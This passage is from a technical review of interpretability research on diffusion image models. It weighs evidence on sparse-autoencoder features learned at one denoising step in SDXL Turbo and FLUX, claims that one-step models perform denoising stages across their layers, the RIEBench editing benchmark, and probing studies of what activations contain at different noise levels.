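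Separate dictionaries also make it hard to say that a concept has evolved, because a feature at $t = 1$ and one at $t = 0.5$ are connected only by their names. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) trains a single dictionary on the whole trajectory, whose features can then be sorted by when they are most active.

It is also unclear whether each stage needs its own dictionary. Tinaz and colleagues did not test whether the features learned at $t = 1$ could edit style in the middle of denoising, or compare them there with the features learned at $t = 0.5$. For the early edits, they used the $t = 1$ dictionary down to $t = 0.6$ and found that it still worked, so features learned from activations at a single step served for two fifths of the trajectory. The experiments are good evidence for editing and measuring at several noise levels, but much weaker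 evidence for learning new features at each one.

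## The view that features from a single step are enough

Surkov and colleagues learn their features from one pass of SDXL Turbo and then use them, without further training, in models that denoise over many steps. The features still account for much of what the activations contain, and adding one of them still changes the image in a recognisable way. If this holds generally, researchers can learn features where doing so takes the least compute and look at other noise levels only to decide when to use them. The multi-step results came late in the project. According to the project's website, EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the first version of the paper was titled "Unpacking SDXL Turbo". The title gained the words "One-Step is Enough" in the version that added the tests on other models.

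### What a one-step model offers

The most obvious advantage of using a single step is that it takes less compute. Generating an image with SDXL using 25 steps and guidance takes 50 passes through the network, so 1.5 million prompts take 75 million passes, compared with 1.5 million for SDXL Turbo at one step. The researcher also has fewer choices to make, because there are no timesteps to choose between and, without guidance, there is only one set of activations per image.

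A one-step model also has the advantage that it must produce a finished image in one pass. The first pass of an ordinary diffusion model returns a blurry average, and its activations need not contain much about fur or brushwork. A one-step student that generates a sharp tiger from pure noise must compute the stripes in its single pass, so a dictionary trained on its activations can include a feature for them. The dictionaries of Surkov and colleagues include features for tiger stripes, giraffe patterns and fur. A dictionary trained on the first step of a 50-step model would be a much less promising substitute for the whole trajectory.

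Surkov and colleagues compare SDXL Turbo and its teacher, SDXL, to models fine-tuned from the same base, and other researchers have successfully averaged the weights of such models. They suggest that their dictionaries should work on most of the 8,700 SDXL adaptations that users have published, though the only SDXL models they tested were Turbo and the base model.

### Reconstructing activations from later steps

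The dictionaries cover four of the eleven cross-attention blocks: down.2.1 in the down-sampling path, mid.0 in the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the up-sampling path. Surkov and colleagues chose them by removing each block's contribution and checking how much this damaged the image. A later measurement on 20 prompts supports the choice: removing any one of the four changes the image by 0.345 to 0.521 in LPIPS, while removing any of the other seven changes it by at most 0.281. However, removing some of the convolutional blocks, which don't read the prompt by cross-attention and have no dictionaries, changes the image even more, by up to 0.851.

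Dictionaries with 20 active features per position explain 66.5 percent (mid.0) to 78.8 percent (down.2.1) of the variance at the single step on which they were trained. To test whether dictionaries transfer to multi-step generation, Surkov and colleagues used ones with 160 active features and generated 100 images each with four-step SDXL Turbo and 20-step SDXL. SDXL, the base model, also works at a higher resolution, with 1,024 positions per image in these blocks instead of 256. They describe the explained variance as high across the whole process, but plot it for every block and step without listing the values.

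This is evidence of shared structure, since a dictionary fitted to one network at one noise level wouldn't necessarily describe another network at twenty noise levels. But explained variance measures only how closely a combination of features adds up to the activation. Each activation here has 1,280 numbers. A dictionary with one positive and one negative direction for each number could rebuild any activation of that width with 1,280 features active, and its features would mean nothing. A limit of 160 active features leaves much less freedom. Even so, if activations pointed in random directions, the 160 best-aligned features out of 5,120 random ones could explain about 43 percent of their variance, given the best choice of strengths. Real activations aren't random in this way, so 43 percent isn't the right baseline for SDXL, but it shows why a claim of high explained variance needs a baseline.

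Surkov and colleagues do not report the most useful comparison, which would be with a dictionary of the same size trained on the later step itself. Tinaz and colleagues found that dictionaries trained separately for each noise level explain less in the middle and at the end of denoising than at the start. A drop in the transferred dictionary's score could therefore occur because the later activations are harder to explain, and a steady score might still be well below what a dictionary trained on that step would reach.

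### Similarity from one step to the next

Explained variance could stay high even if different features accounted for it at each step. Surkov and colleagues therefore compared each step's code, its list of 5,120 feature strengths, with the next step's. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two codes have the same proportions and 0 when they share no active feature. They plot the values and report that the set of active features settles quickly and that neighbouring steps then overlap strongly for most of denoising.

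The code can overlap strongly between neighbouring steps and still change a lot over the whole trajectory. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. If every step turned the code by that angle in the same direction, after five steps it would share no active features with the first code, and a 20-step run has 19 transitions. If the change at each step were unrelated to the one before, the similarity between the first and last codes would be about $0.95^{19}$, or 0.38. With a similarity of 0.99 between neighbours, it would still fall to 0.83. The similarity between neighbours also depends on the sampler, because smaller steps make neighbours more alike. Measuring how much of the first code remains at the end requires comparing distant steps.

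The phrase "settles quickly" implies that the fastest change comes near the start of denoising, at the noise level where the dictionary learned its features. The training step is therefore probably the least typical one, at least in which features are active. This fits the view that the model does something different in its first steps, though the features may still be useful later.

Even if a feature kept the same direction at every step, its meaning could still change. The later layers that use the direction also receive the noise level as an input, so they could respond to the same direction differently at different steps. Testing whether they do requires an intervention.

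### Adding one-step features during multi-step generation

Surkov and colleagues show that the same features work in SDXL Turbo with one step, SDXL Turbo with four, and SDXL with 25. Feature 2301 in down.2.1, for example, makes people and animals look "evil" in all three. In SDXL they had to account for guidance, because adding the tiger feature to both the prompted and the unprompted pass produced no stripes, even at twice the usual strength.

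Surkov and colleagues also trained a dictionary on FLUX-schnell at one step, using activations from layer 18 for a million prompts. The dictionary has 12,288 features, with 20 active at a time. These features steer FLUX-schnell at four steps and FLUX-dev, a slower model in the same family, at 25 steps. To get good images, they added a feature to every layer from 18 onwards. Adding it at only one layer took much greater strength and left more artefacts. The FLUX results extend the claim to a diffusion transformer, but for FLUX-dev the evidence is example images.

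An edit that runs through all 25 steps can succeed even if the feature has its intended effect at only a few of them, so edits limited to part of the run are more informative. Surkov and colleagues tried seven features on two pictures, a pirate and a cat. They switched each feature on at step 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 and left it on until the end, and they also tried separate windows of five steps. Edits that started at step 0 changed the picture a great deal, and those that started later preserved more of it. The features of up.0.1, such as stripes and fur, began to work later than those of down.2.1.

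This agrees with the order that Tinaz and colleagues found. It also avoids a difficulty in their style experiment, where they had to match features from separate dictionaries by name, because here the feature is the same in every window. But the early and late features come from different blocks, so it is impossible to tell whether the difference in timing comes from the content or the block. The evidence is also limited to pictures, with hand-chosen strengths between 1 and 10, and the features come from an earlier set of dictionaries with only 10 features active at a time. No one scored whether "evil" at step 20 is a weaker form of "evil" at step 0 or something else.

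One of the seven features gives images a cartoon look, which is a matter of style, even though it belongs to down.2.1, whose features work early. Tinaz and colleagues produced their cartoon effect in the middle of denoising and failed to produce artistic style at the start, but they edited only the bottleneck of an older model. How early style can be changed may depend partly on where in the network the edit is made.

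Older work supports acting at a single step. In *HSpace Sparse Autoencoders*, Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues changed one unit of a sparse autoencoder at one time step of a diffusion model and obtained meaningful changes in the output. One well-placed edit can therefore be enough, but this result does not show that the same edit would work at any step.

### What the blocks do

Learning features separately for each block also shows how the functions of SDXL Turbo's blocks differ. SDXL users already called down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block, based on the effects of changing them. Surkov and colleagues also label up.0.0 a "detail" block and describe the features in each block.

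For each down.2.1 feature, GPT-4o wrote a short caption based on images that activate the feature to different degrees. The captions include eyewear, spectator seating in sports venues, and yarn, so "composition" here mostly means which things the scene contains. When the model draws a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, removing one feature takes away the strings of lights and removing another takes away the umbrellas. The up.0.0 features represent smaller parts, such as suit buttons, collars or an animal's lower jaw. The up.0.1 features change light, colour and surface. Strengthening one of them can turn an area orange, and removing it can turn the same area blue.

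Several measurements, all made on one-step images, support these descriptions:

| | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the image when the block is removed (LPIPS) | 0.512 | 0.345 | 0.395 | 0.521 |
| Similarity of images that activate the same feature | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| The same for single neurons | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Match with the word "texture" when only one feature is on | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
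| Spread of colours where a feature is active | 86.2 | 84.7 | 86.3 | 73.8 |
| Pixel change inside the feature's region, strength 5 | 101.4 | 33.2 | 63.6 | 68.6 |
| Pixel change outside it, strength 5 | 78.7 | 15.2 | 23.3 | 21.9 |

Random pairs of images have a similarity of 0.57, and pairs from the same prompt 0.89, so the features are fairly specific. With an empty prompt and every other feature in the block turned off, up.0.1 features produce images that CLIP matches with "texture" more closely than it does photographs of real textures, which score 0.18. Their regions also vary least in colour. An edit in up.0.1 affects its own region about three times as much as the rest of the image, and an edit in down.2.1 only 1.3 times as much, as one would expect if down.2.1 controls the whole scene. (The paper's caption for the last two measurements reverses inside and outside, but its text requires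 the order given here.)

Surkov and colleagues also tested whether down.2.1 features cause what their captions describe. They turned on one feature with an empty prompt and compared the resulting image with the feature's caption. The average CLIP similarity was 0.19, close to the 0.21 between the captions and the images that naturally activate the features, and above the 0.12 for random images. The test is fair because the captioning procedure never used the empty-prompt images. However, a feature does not always activate when a prompt resembles its caption. On the 100 prompts closest to a feature's caption, the feature was active somewhere in 60 percent of images, compared with 6 percent for random prompts.

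The bottleneck's role remains unclear. Many of its features mark positions, such as the left edge of the main object or the lower right of a face, and changing them has subtle effects. If the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion v1.4 has a similarly modest role, that would help explain why Tinaz and colleagues needed such extreme strengths to move objects by changing features there.

Surkov and colleagues suggest, as a preliminary hypothesis, that down.2.1 determines the composition, up.0.0 adds detail and up.0.1 fills in colour and texture. Other researchers have seen a similar order over denoising steps. The roles overlap, since down.2.1 also holds the cartoon feature, and Surkov and colleagues' conference slides list changing style among its uses.

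### Editing images with RIEBench

Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench to measure the effect of their features on a larger set of images. It tests editing by changing activations during generation. Each example has two prompts that differ in one respect. In one pair, the first prompt asks for a leopard on a rock and the second for a bird in the same place. SDXL Turbo generates both images in four steps from the same noise, and a segmentation model outlines the leopard and the bird. The researchers then generate the bird image again, adding leopard features inside the outline and subtracting bird features.

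To choose which features to move, they averaged each feature's strength over the four steps and the outlined region, and ranked the features by

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s^{\text{source}}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'} s^{\text{source}}_{\rho'}} - \frac{s^{\text{target}}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'} s^{\text{target}}_{\rho'}},$$

where $s_\rho$ is the average strength of feature $\rho$, the source is the leopard image and the target is the bird image. A feature that takes up a larger share of the total in the leopard than in the bird gets a positive score. The edit adds features from the top of the list and subtracts features from the bottom.

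The researchers discarded examples in which the model or the segmentation had failed, leaving 296 across nine kinds of edit. A good edit raises the image's CLIP similarity to the new prompt while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original image small. They compared moving 40 to 640 features, moving 12,800 to 204,800 individual neurons, and activation steering, which adds the block's whole output averaged over the source region and subtracts the same average for the target region.

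Features, steering and neurons did about equally well in most categories. Features and steering were better than neurons at changing content, colour, material and style, while neurons were better at replacing objects when large changes to the image were allowed. None of the methods could change a pose, because each adds the same update at every position in the region. Deleted objects often reappeared elsewhere. Overall, features do not give better edits than plain steering. Their advantages are that the same range of edits takes 320 times fewer features than neurons, and that a person can inspect them, although few people would inspect 640 features for one edit.

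RIEBench is the best quantitative evidence that one-step features have effects in a multi-step process, but it gives limited evidence that a feature has the same effect at each step, because the edit uses strengths recorded separately at each of the four steps. The features together rebuild the block's output, so as their number grows, the result approaches steering, apart from the reconstruction error. Success with 640 features could therefore reflect the ability to reconstruct activations, which explained variance already measures, so success with 40 is stronger evidence. Surkov and colleagues ran the benchmark on four-step SDXL Turbo and one-step FLUX-schnell, so for 20- or 25-step models the evidence from edits remains visual.

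In the benchmark, up.0.1 supplies most of the selected features for edits of colour, material, background and style, and up.0.0 supplies most for the other categories. Down.2.1 supplies few, which surprised Surkov and colleagues given its strong effects elsewhere. The selection method may explain this. It looks for differences between two images made from the same noise and nearly the same prompt. These images will share much of their composition, so a block that controls composition can still contribute few features.

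### Features that a single step can miss

A dictionary learns only directions that help to reconstruct its training data. SDXL Turbo's single pass starts from pure noise, so the network has to generate everything the prompt doesn't specify. Late in an ordinary multi-step run, the input is already almost a finished picture, and much of the task is to recognise what is there and remove the remaining noise. Features for that task, such as one that separates a real edge from noise, might never be active in the one-step data. A one-step model also would not necessarily represent the uncertainty between several possible layouts the way an early multi-step pass does.

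High explained variance can't rule out such gaps, because it weights features by the size of their contribution. If a feature that exists only at low noise accounts for 1 percent of the variance there, losing it lowers the score by only one percentage point, even though that feature could determine whether an eye looks right.

Surkov and colleagues claim that autoencoders trained on one step generalise to four-step SDXL Turbo and to the SDXL base model without additional training, and elsewhere that one step is enough to learn meaningful features that apply to multi-step denoising. The evidence supports this for the models they tried. These claims are narrower than the paper's title, which, read alone, suggests that one step is enough to understand how an image forms. They recommend further methods for following connections between parts of the network and across denoising steps, and they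 could not have made their own edits in separate time windows in a one-step model.

To test directly whether a one-step dictionary is complete, researchers could train a second dictionary on late steps of SDXL and look for features that have no close match in the first. Adding those features during generation would then show whether they control anything visible. If they did not, the one-step dictionary would be enough for most practical purposes, even with some features missing.

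## The view that a one-step model performs the stages across its layers

A one-step model does in a single pass what its teacher does in dozens. Asiimwe and colleagues propose that its layers divide this work much as the teacher's denoising steps do. When they converted the activations after each block of several one-step models into pictures, the pictures changed from noise to a finished image over the pass. They call this "depth as time". If they are right, distillation moves the denoising trajectory into the network, where researchers could study it without running many steps.

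The pictures become cleaner with depth, and an earlier study of a different model found something similar. But ordinary many-step diffusion transformers also reduce noise from block to block within each pass, and some of the most striking patterns follow from the formula that converts activations into pictures. The evidence that one-step models refine an image gradually is stronger than the evidence that they go through their teacher's stages.

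### Models that jump between noise levels

Asiimwe and colleagues attribute the effect to the task a network learns. Many one-step models learn to go from pure noise to an image in one step, and also to take an image from any noise level $t$ to a lower level $r$.

FLUX-schnell receives only $t$, and the sampler sets $r$. The same is true of SANA-Sprint, a small text-to-image model trained with both a consistency loss and adversarial distillation.

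MeanFlow receives both levels. It predicts the average velocity over the whole interval,

$$u(x_t,t,r) = \frac{1}{t-r}\int_r^t v(x_s,s)\,ds ,$$

so that the single jump $x_r = x_t - (t-r)\,u$ lands on the path. In the two-point example, the path from $x = 5$ at $\sigma = 10$ starts with a slope of 0.495, and a straight line with that slope ends at 0.05, the blurry average. The average slope of the whole path is 0.4, and a line with that slope ends at $+1$. Training doesn't require the integral. Multiplying both sides by $t-r$ and differentiating with respect to $t$ gives

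$$u = v - (t-r)\frac{du}{dt},$$

and the network trains towards the right-hand side, using its own current output for the derivative. When $r = t$, the target is the ordinary velocity, so MeanFlow also learns what an ordinary diffusion model learns.

Shortcut models, from Frans et al., in *One Step Diffusion via Shortcut Models*, receive the noise level and a step size $d$. Their training asks one jump of size $2d$ to agree with two jumps of size $d$:

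$$s(x_t,t,2d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s(x_t,t,d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s(x_{t-d},\,t-d,\,d).$$

At $d = 0$ they too learn the ordinary velocity.

Drifting models, which Deng and colleagues proposed in 2026, have no such task. Their training only pushes the distribution of generated images towards the distribution of real ones, and the network receives neither a noise level nor an endpoint. Asiimwe and colleagues use them as a negative control. Most of their comparisons use 12-block versions of MeanFlow, Shortcut and drifting models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

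### Turning each layer into a picture

The output-head readout applies the model's last layer, the head, to the residual stream after block $i$ of $L$, as if every later block added nothing. The head normalizes the activation, rescales it according to the noise level and applies a linear map. In most of these models the result is a velocity, $v_i$.

To turn a velocity into a picture, start from $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ and $v = \epsilon - x_0$. Subtracting $(t-r)v$ from $x_t$ leaves $(1-r)x_0 + r\epsilon$, which is the noisy image at level $r$. The same subtraction with $v_i$ gives the picture that block $i$ implies:

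$$\tilde{x}_r^{\,i} = x_t - (t-r)\,v_i .$$

In one-step generation, $t = 1$, $r = 0$ and the input is pure noise, so $\tilde{x}_0^{\,i} = \epsilon - v_i$, where $v_i$ is the head's output. If $v_i$ were zero, the picture would be the input noise. The picture can be clean only if $v_i$ contains the noise at full strength, to cancel $\epsilon$.

Language-model researchers have used the same idea since 2020 under the name logit lens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains that the logit lens applies the model's last layer to earlier activations, producing guesses about the next word that improve in later layers. A later version, the tuned lens, first fits a correction for each layer, because the last layer was trained only on the final activations.

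### How quickly the pictures approach the finished image

Asiimwe and colleagues first measure how far each block's picture is from the final one, as a fraction of the largest distance in the same pass:

$$\rho(i) = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x}_0^{\,i} - \tilde{x}_0^{\,L}\rVert}{\max_j \lVert \tilde{x}_0^{\,j} - \tilde{x}_0^{\,L}\rVert}.$$

Averaged over 32 examples, this falls fairly steadily through the layers of FLUX-schnell and MeanFlow. It does not fall steadily in the drifting model, where recognisable structure appears mainly in the later blocks. In a toy problem with eight clusters of points, a student distilled from a 64-step teacher also approaches its answer layer by layer, but takes a different path from the teacher's.

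Since $\rho$ is zero at the last block by definition, only the shape of its decline is informative. Asiimwe and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on FLUX-schnell with two other readouts. With a random linear map as the readout, $\rho$ stays close to 1 until the last few blocks. The gradual decline is thus specific to the directions that the head uses, and most of the activation changes a lot until near the end.

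For the other readout, they fitted a linear map to reproduce the head's output from the final activations, then applied it to the earlier ones. It gives nearly the same curve as the head. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because for a given noise level the head itself is close to a linear map of the normalised activation, so the fit mostly reproduces the head.

*Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) describes an earlier and more independent check, which used a separate linear map for each layer of a 36-layer one-step generator, trained to predict the final output. The shallow layers yield coarse structure and the deeper ones fine detail, and the paper likewise compares this to a diffusion process compressed into one pass. The evidence is a single figure, and the method favours this result because each map minimises squared error, so any layer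 from which fine detail is hard to read produces a blurry picture. The figure does show that fine detail becomes linearly readable in deeper layers than coarse structure does.

This generator does not show whether refinement depends on learning jumps between noise levels. Its developers first distilled it from a diffusion model with a consistency loss, which teaches such jumps, and then finished with adversarial training that used real images instead of a teacher. The way its layers divide the work may have come from the distillation or from the diffusion model itself.

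### Each picture as a mixture of noise and the final image

A shrinking distance does not by itself mean denoising, since any process that converges would produce it. Asiimwe and colleagues therefore tested whether each block's picture resembles a noisy version of the final image. For each block they fitted two numbers, the same for all images, in

$$\tilde{x}_0^{\,i} \approx \alpha_i\,\tilde{x}_0^{\,L} + \sigma_i\,\epsilon .$$

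The experiment used 256 passes per model, 179 to fit the numbers and 77 to test them. The score is the squared error of the fit divided by the squared error of predicting the final image, so 0 is perfect and 1 means the fit is no better than that prediction. MeanFlow averages about 0.10 across blocks and the drifting model about 0.47.

If the layers followed the teacher's schedule, both coefficients would lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as $1-t$ and $t$ do. At MeanFlow's fourth block, $\alpha_4$ is 2.18 and $\sigma_4$ is $-6.04$. Because $\sigma_4$ is negative, the picture contains the negative of the input noise and does not lie on the trajectory that starts from that noise, even though its ratio of noise to image, ignoring sign, is about 2.8 to 1, as in a noisy image at $t = 0.73$. Asiimwe and colleagues conclude that the layers follow a schedule of their own.

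The readout formula, $v_i = \epsilon - \tilde{x}_0^{\,i}$, helps explain the odd values. It gives a velocity of about $7.04\,\epsilon - 2.18\,\tilde{x}_0^{\,L}$ at block 4 and $\epsilon - \tilde{x}_0^{\,L}$ at the last block. The head's output at block 4 therefore already contains a faint image, but about seven times too much noise. One likely reason is that the head rescales every activation to the same size. An early activation that contains little besides noise would then produce far too much noise in the output, and the excess would shrink as later blocks add other content.

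The low error is also less impressive than it looks, because the noise term is so large that it dominates the error measure. Suppose the error at block 4 equals the average of 0.10, and the final latent image has a variance of about 1 and is uncorrelated with the noise. The unexplained part of the picture then has a variance of about 4, nearly as much as the image part. It could contain a great deal of structure that is neither the input noise nor the final image.

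The comparison with the drifting model has a more serious problem, because the two models' heads predict different things. A drifting model's head outputs the image directly, and decoding does not add the input noise, so the head never has to output noise. MeanFlow's head must output the noise at full strength for the final image to be clean. Asiimwe and colleagues find that the drifting model's noise coefficient is close to zero at every block and take this as a sign that it does not denoise, but the contrast with MeanFlow could come from what the two heads predict. They did rule out another possible cause, the way each head normalises activations, by swapping the two methods.

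*Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) shows that what a many-step model predicts has a large effect on its activations. In 16 by 16 patches of real images, 8 of 768 directions account for 90 percent of the variance, but it takes 668 to account for the same share of the variance in the velocity, which includes noise. A plain network that predicts velocity has to carry all this noise through every layer to the output. A one-step model with MeanFlow's task and a head that predicts the clean image would be a much better test of whether the task matters.

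### Denoising and then adding noise back

When MeanFlow takes several steps, its early jumps end at an image that is still noisy. The pictures $\tilde{x}_r^{\,i}$ become cleaner than this target in the middle of the network and noisier again in the last blocks, rather than approaching it directly. Asiimwe and colleagues found this "denoise-then-renoise" pattern in MeanFlow on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, and in a two-step Shortcut model. In the Shortcut model, the balance of coarse and fine patterns also moves towards that of a clean image and then back.

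The network may reuse one calculation for every endpoint $r$. The average of the clean images that fit the input is useful whatever the endpoint, so the network might compute it first and then adjust for $r$. *Understanding, Accelerating, and Improving MeanFlow Training* (2026) offers indirect support by showing that MeanFlow reaches its usual quality with 2.5 times less training when training establishes the ordinary velocity first and emphasizes long jumps later.

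The pattern also has a simpler explanation. Both kinds of picture come from the same $v_i$, and eliminating $v_i$ from the two formulas gives

$$\tilde{x}_r^{\,i} = \frac{r}{t}\,x_t + \left(1-\frac{r}{t}\right)\tilde{x}_0^{\,i} .$$

Every picture of the noisy endpoint is thus a fixed mixture of the input and the clean-image estimate. On the first step, where the input is pure noise, the noise coefficient is $r + (1-r)\,\sigma_i$. If $r = 0.5$, this coefficient is zero when $\sigma_i = -1$. In one-step generation, $\sigma_i$ rises from well below $-1$ to 0, so the coefficient starts negative, passes through zero and ends at 0.5, and the picture looks noisy, then clean, then noisy again.

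At the block where this picture is cleanest, the clean-image estimate from the same activation still contains the inverted noise at full strength, so the pattern is not separate evidence that the network first computes a clean image and then adds noise. Researchers could test for a shared calculation by running the network on the same noisy image with different endpoints and finding the block where the activations diverge.

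### Compressing the network into one repeated block

If all the blocks perform steps of one process, a single block that runs repeatedly should be able to replace them. Asiimwe and colleagues built such a student for MeanFlow. It keeps the original's input layer and head, and between them it applies one block as many times as the original has blocks. Each application receives its position in the sequence, which they call an internal clock. With $H_k$ for the original's activation after block $k$ and $h_k$ for the student's, training minimises

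$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\lVert h_k-H_k\rVert^2}{\lVert H_k\rVert^2} + \lVert \hat{x}_0-\hat{x}_0^{\text{orig}}\rVert^2 .$$

The second term compares the finished images. Training needs no real pictures, only noise and class labels.

The larger MeanFlow model shrinks from 459 million parameters to 27.6 million. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, rises from 4.0 to 11.7. Further training brings it down to 4.9, or to 4.04 for a student with two alternating blocks and 46.5 million parameters. This further training uses real images and directly minimises a Fréchet distance, partly on the same Inception features that FID uses. The original model was not trained this way, so 11.7 is the fairer figure to compare with its 4.0.

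In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, the same repeated block reached an FID of 21.3 with the clock and 45.5 without it, so the block must do somewhat different things at different depths.

The drifting model compresses much worse, with an FID of 47.1, but it differs from MeanFlow in several ways that could matter:

| | MeanFlow, 12 blocks | Drifting, 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The head outputs | velocity | image |
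| Average error of the mixture fit | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Growth in activation size across depth | 22.9 times | 141.5 times |
| Parameters, original and compressed | 131M and 16.0M | 132.7M and 15.8M |
| FID, original | 6.17 | 1.75 |
| FID, compressed, no further training | 15.61 | 47.09 |

Because the drifting model's activations grow so much, Asiimwe and colleagues trained its student to match only the direction of those activations. A single block may struggle to produce such growth, regardless of the process the original model carries out. The failure of this one training method is weak evidence that no compact version of the model exists.

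The comparison with a sampler is also limited because a diffusion sampler can usually take somewhat larger steps without retraining. When the two-block version of the compressed 24-block model is run with 12 applications instead of 24, its FID rises from 4.04 to 475. A student trained with 12 applications from the start reaches 5.25. The repeated block has learned particular jumps between layers and does not generalize to larger ones.

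Repeated blocks also work in many-step models, which don't have to fit a whole trajectory into one pass. *LoopREG* (2026) repeats a shared block inside such a model, with guidance from a pretrained image encoder. A version trained with two repetitions improves from an FID of 14.71 to 5.34 when run with three. *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026) takes a similar approach to text-to-image generation and finds that repetition degrades spatial information unless the intermediate results are also supervised. Asiimwe and colleagues supervise every intermediate state, which may be one reason their compression works. Successfully replacing many layers with a repeated block shows that the layers do related work, but not that this work corresponds to the teacher's denoising steps.

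### What a many-step model does in one pass

Asiimwe and colleagues did not decode the many-step teacher layer by layer, which is the most important baseline. They show the teacher only along its sampling steps. This baseline matters because gradual refinement across depth is common in networks with a residual stream. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) cites experiments that removed or swapped layers as evidence for it, and it also occurs in language models without any denoising.

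Many-step diffusion models show it too. Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion*, measured how much a layer's activations depend on the noise in the input. They let $N$ be the average squared change in the normalised activations when the noise changes and the image stays the same, and $S$ the change when the image changes and the noise stays the same. The noise fraction is

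$$\frac{N}{N+S}.$$

For very noisy inputs, it falls from layer to layer within a single pass. In the deep layers it is low, while the activations spread over many more directions, which the final layer then reduces to the output. This happens both in JiT, which predicts the clean image, and in SiT-XL, which predicts velocity. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out one general cause in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*. Attention averages over positions, and averaging $N$ positions with equal weights shrinks independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. This explains only part of the fall, because the residual connection also carries the noisy input around the attention layer.

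The roles of the blocks also look similar. *LayerSync* (2025) reports that the blocks of a trained SiT fall into three groups, which handle local features, global features and the conversion to output. *BlockDance* (2025) describes the deep blocks of many-step transformers as refining details.

The one-step models could have got their order from such networks. FLUX-schnell comes from a diffusion teacher, and *Towards Training One-Step Diffusion Models Without Distillation* finds that one-step students need to start from the teacher's weights. MeanFlow and Shortcut can be trained without a teacher, but they still learn to predict the ordinary velocity. When FLUX-schnell samples in several steps, each step shows its own refinement across the layers. We would expect this if refinement happened in every pass, although the clean-image estimate is nearly final after the first step.

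Ning and colleagues' measurements of the noise fraction don't quite supply the missing baseline, because they cover only noise levels from 0.5 to 0.9. At those levels the input still contains some of the image, and the network can separate it from the noise. At $t = 1$ there is no image to recover, and a one-step model must use the noise to determine what it draws. The direct test would be to decode the many-step FLUX-dev block by block at $t = 1$ and fit the same mixture. If its pictures changed in a similar way across the blocks but ended at a blurry average, the one-step model would differ only in its sharp result.

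No independent replication or published dispute of the results of Asiimwe and colleagues, which date from October 2026, seems to have appeared so far.

### Whether composition comes before style

Even if the pictures become cleaner in the same way as along the trajectory, layout need not come before style. The mixture fit is evidence against that order, because it multiplies the whole final image by one number per block. If the fit were exact, layout and texture would fade in together, so any difference in their timing would have to be in what the fit leaves unexplained.

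The pictures could still look as if coarse structure came first. Natural images have much stronger coarse patterns than fine ones, so as the same noise fades from both, large shapes become visible long before texture does. To separate real stages from this effect, researchers could fit $\alpha_i$ separately for coarse and fine patterns, or predict object outlines from each block, as Tinaz and colleagues did at three noise levels.

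Interventions would be even more informative. Asiimwe and colleagues decode activations but do not edit them to see whether layout and style respond at different depths. The closest evidence is the division of roles Surkov and colleagues found among the blocks of SDXL Turbo. In a one-step transformer, researchers could run the model on two different noise samples, copy one run's activations into the other at a chosen block, and record which run's layout and which run's style the final image has. If copying at an early block transferred both, and copying only the later blocks' updates transferred style but not layout, the order across depth would match the order Tinaz and colleagues found over denoising time.

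## Which noise levels carry which information

Researchers measured what diffusion activations contain at different noise levels before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on them. Most of these studies use the network to analyse existing photographs, and the others read its activations while it generates images. Neither kind requires naming features or adding them to the network, so both can be used to check the order that Tinaz and colleagues found. The studies of generation broadly agree that layout comes first. The studies of photographs measure something different, and their results do not translate directly into stages of denoising.

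### Probing photographs

In the standard experiment, researchers add noise to thousands of labelled photographs, run the network once on each and record the activations of one layer. They then train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations. Repeating the experiment at other noise levels and layers shows where the labels are easiest to decode.

Probes on noised photographs test what the network can recover about the photograph, rather than what it will generate. At pure noise, nothing of the photograph remains and the classifier can do no better than chance, but under a deterministic sampler the same noise and the prompt already determine the whole image. These probes can therefore underestimate how early content becomes decodable in deterministic generation, although for an ideal random sampler they agree with probes run during generation. They also usually use an empty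 prompt and no guidance, whereas guidance leads a sampler to noisy images that differ somewhat from noised photographs.

The early studies used diffusion activations for practical tasks. Baranchuk and colleagues segmented images from few labelled examples. DIFT, a method by Tang and colleagues, finds matching points in two pictures, such as the same ear on two cats, by comparing activations at noise label 261 on Stable Diffusion's scale of 1,000. *CleanDIFT* (Stracke, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) reports that two later methods for the same task, which add activations from another network, use labels 100 and 50. The best noise level evidently depends on the method as well as the content.

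### Layers, noise levels and architectures in Revelio

Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Revelio*, made the most systematic comparison. They trained a four-layer convolutional classifier on activations from four models, using an empty prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 are U-Nets that work on latents, DeepFloyd-IF works directly on pixels, and DiT is a diffusion transformer. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, in percent, on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of photos of cat and dog breeds.

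| Model and layer | Label 25 (little noise) | Label 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, bottleneck | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, second up-sampling block | 88.6 | 86.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, bottleneck | 56.8 | 56.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, second up-sampling block | 84.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepFloyd-IF, bottleneck | 61.2 | 54.1 |
| DeepFloyd-IF, second up-sampling block | 84.1 | 76.1 |
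| DiT, block 10 | 87.5 | 80.9 |
| DiT, block 14 | 88.6 | 83.0 |

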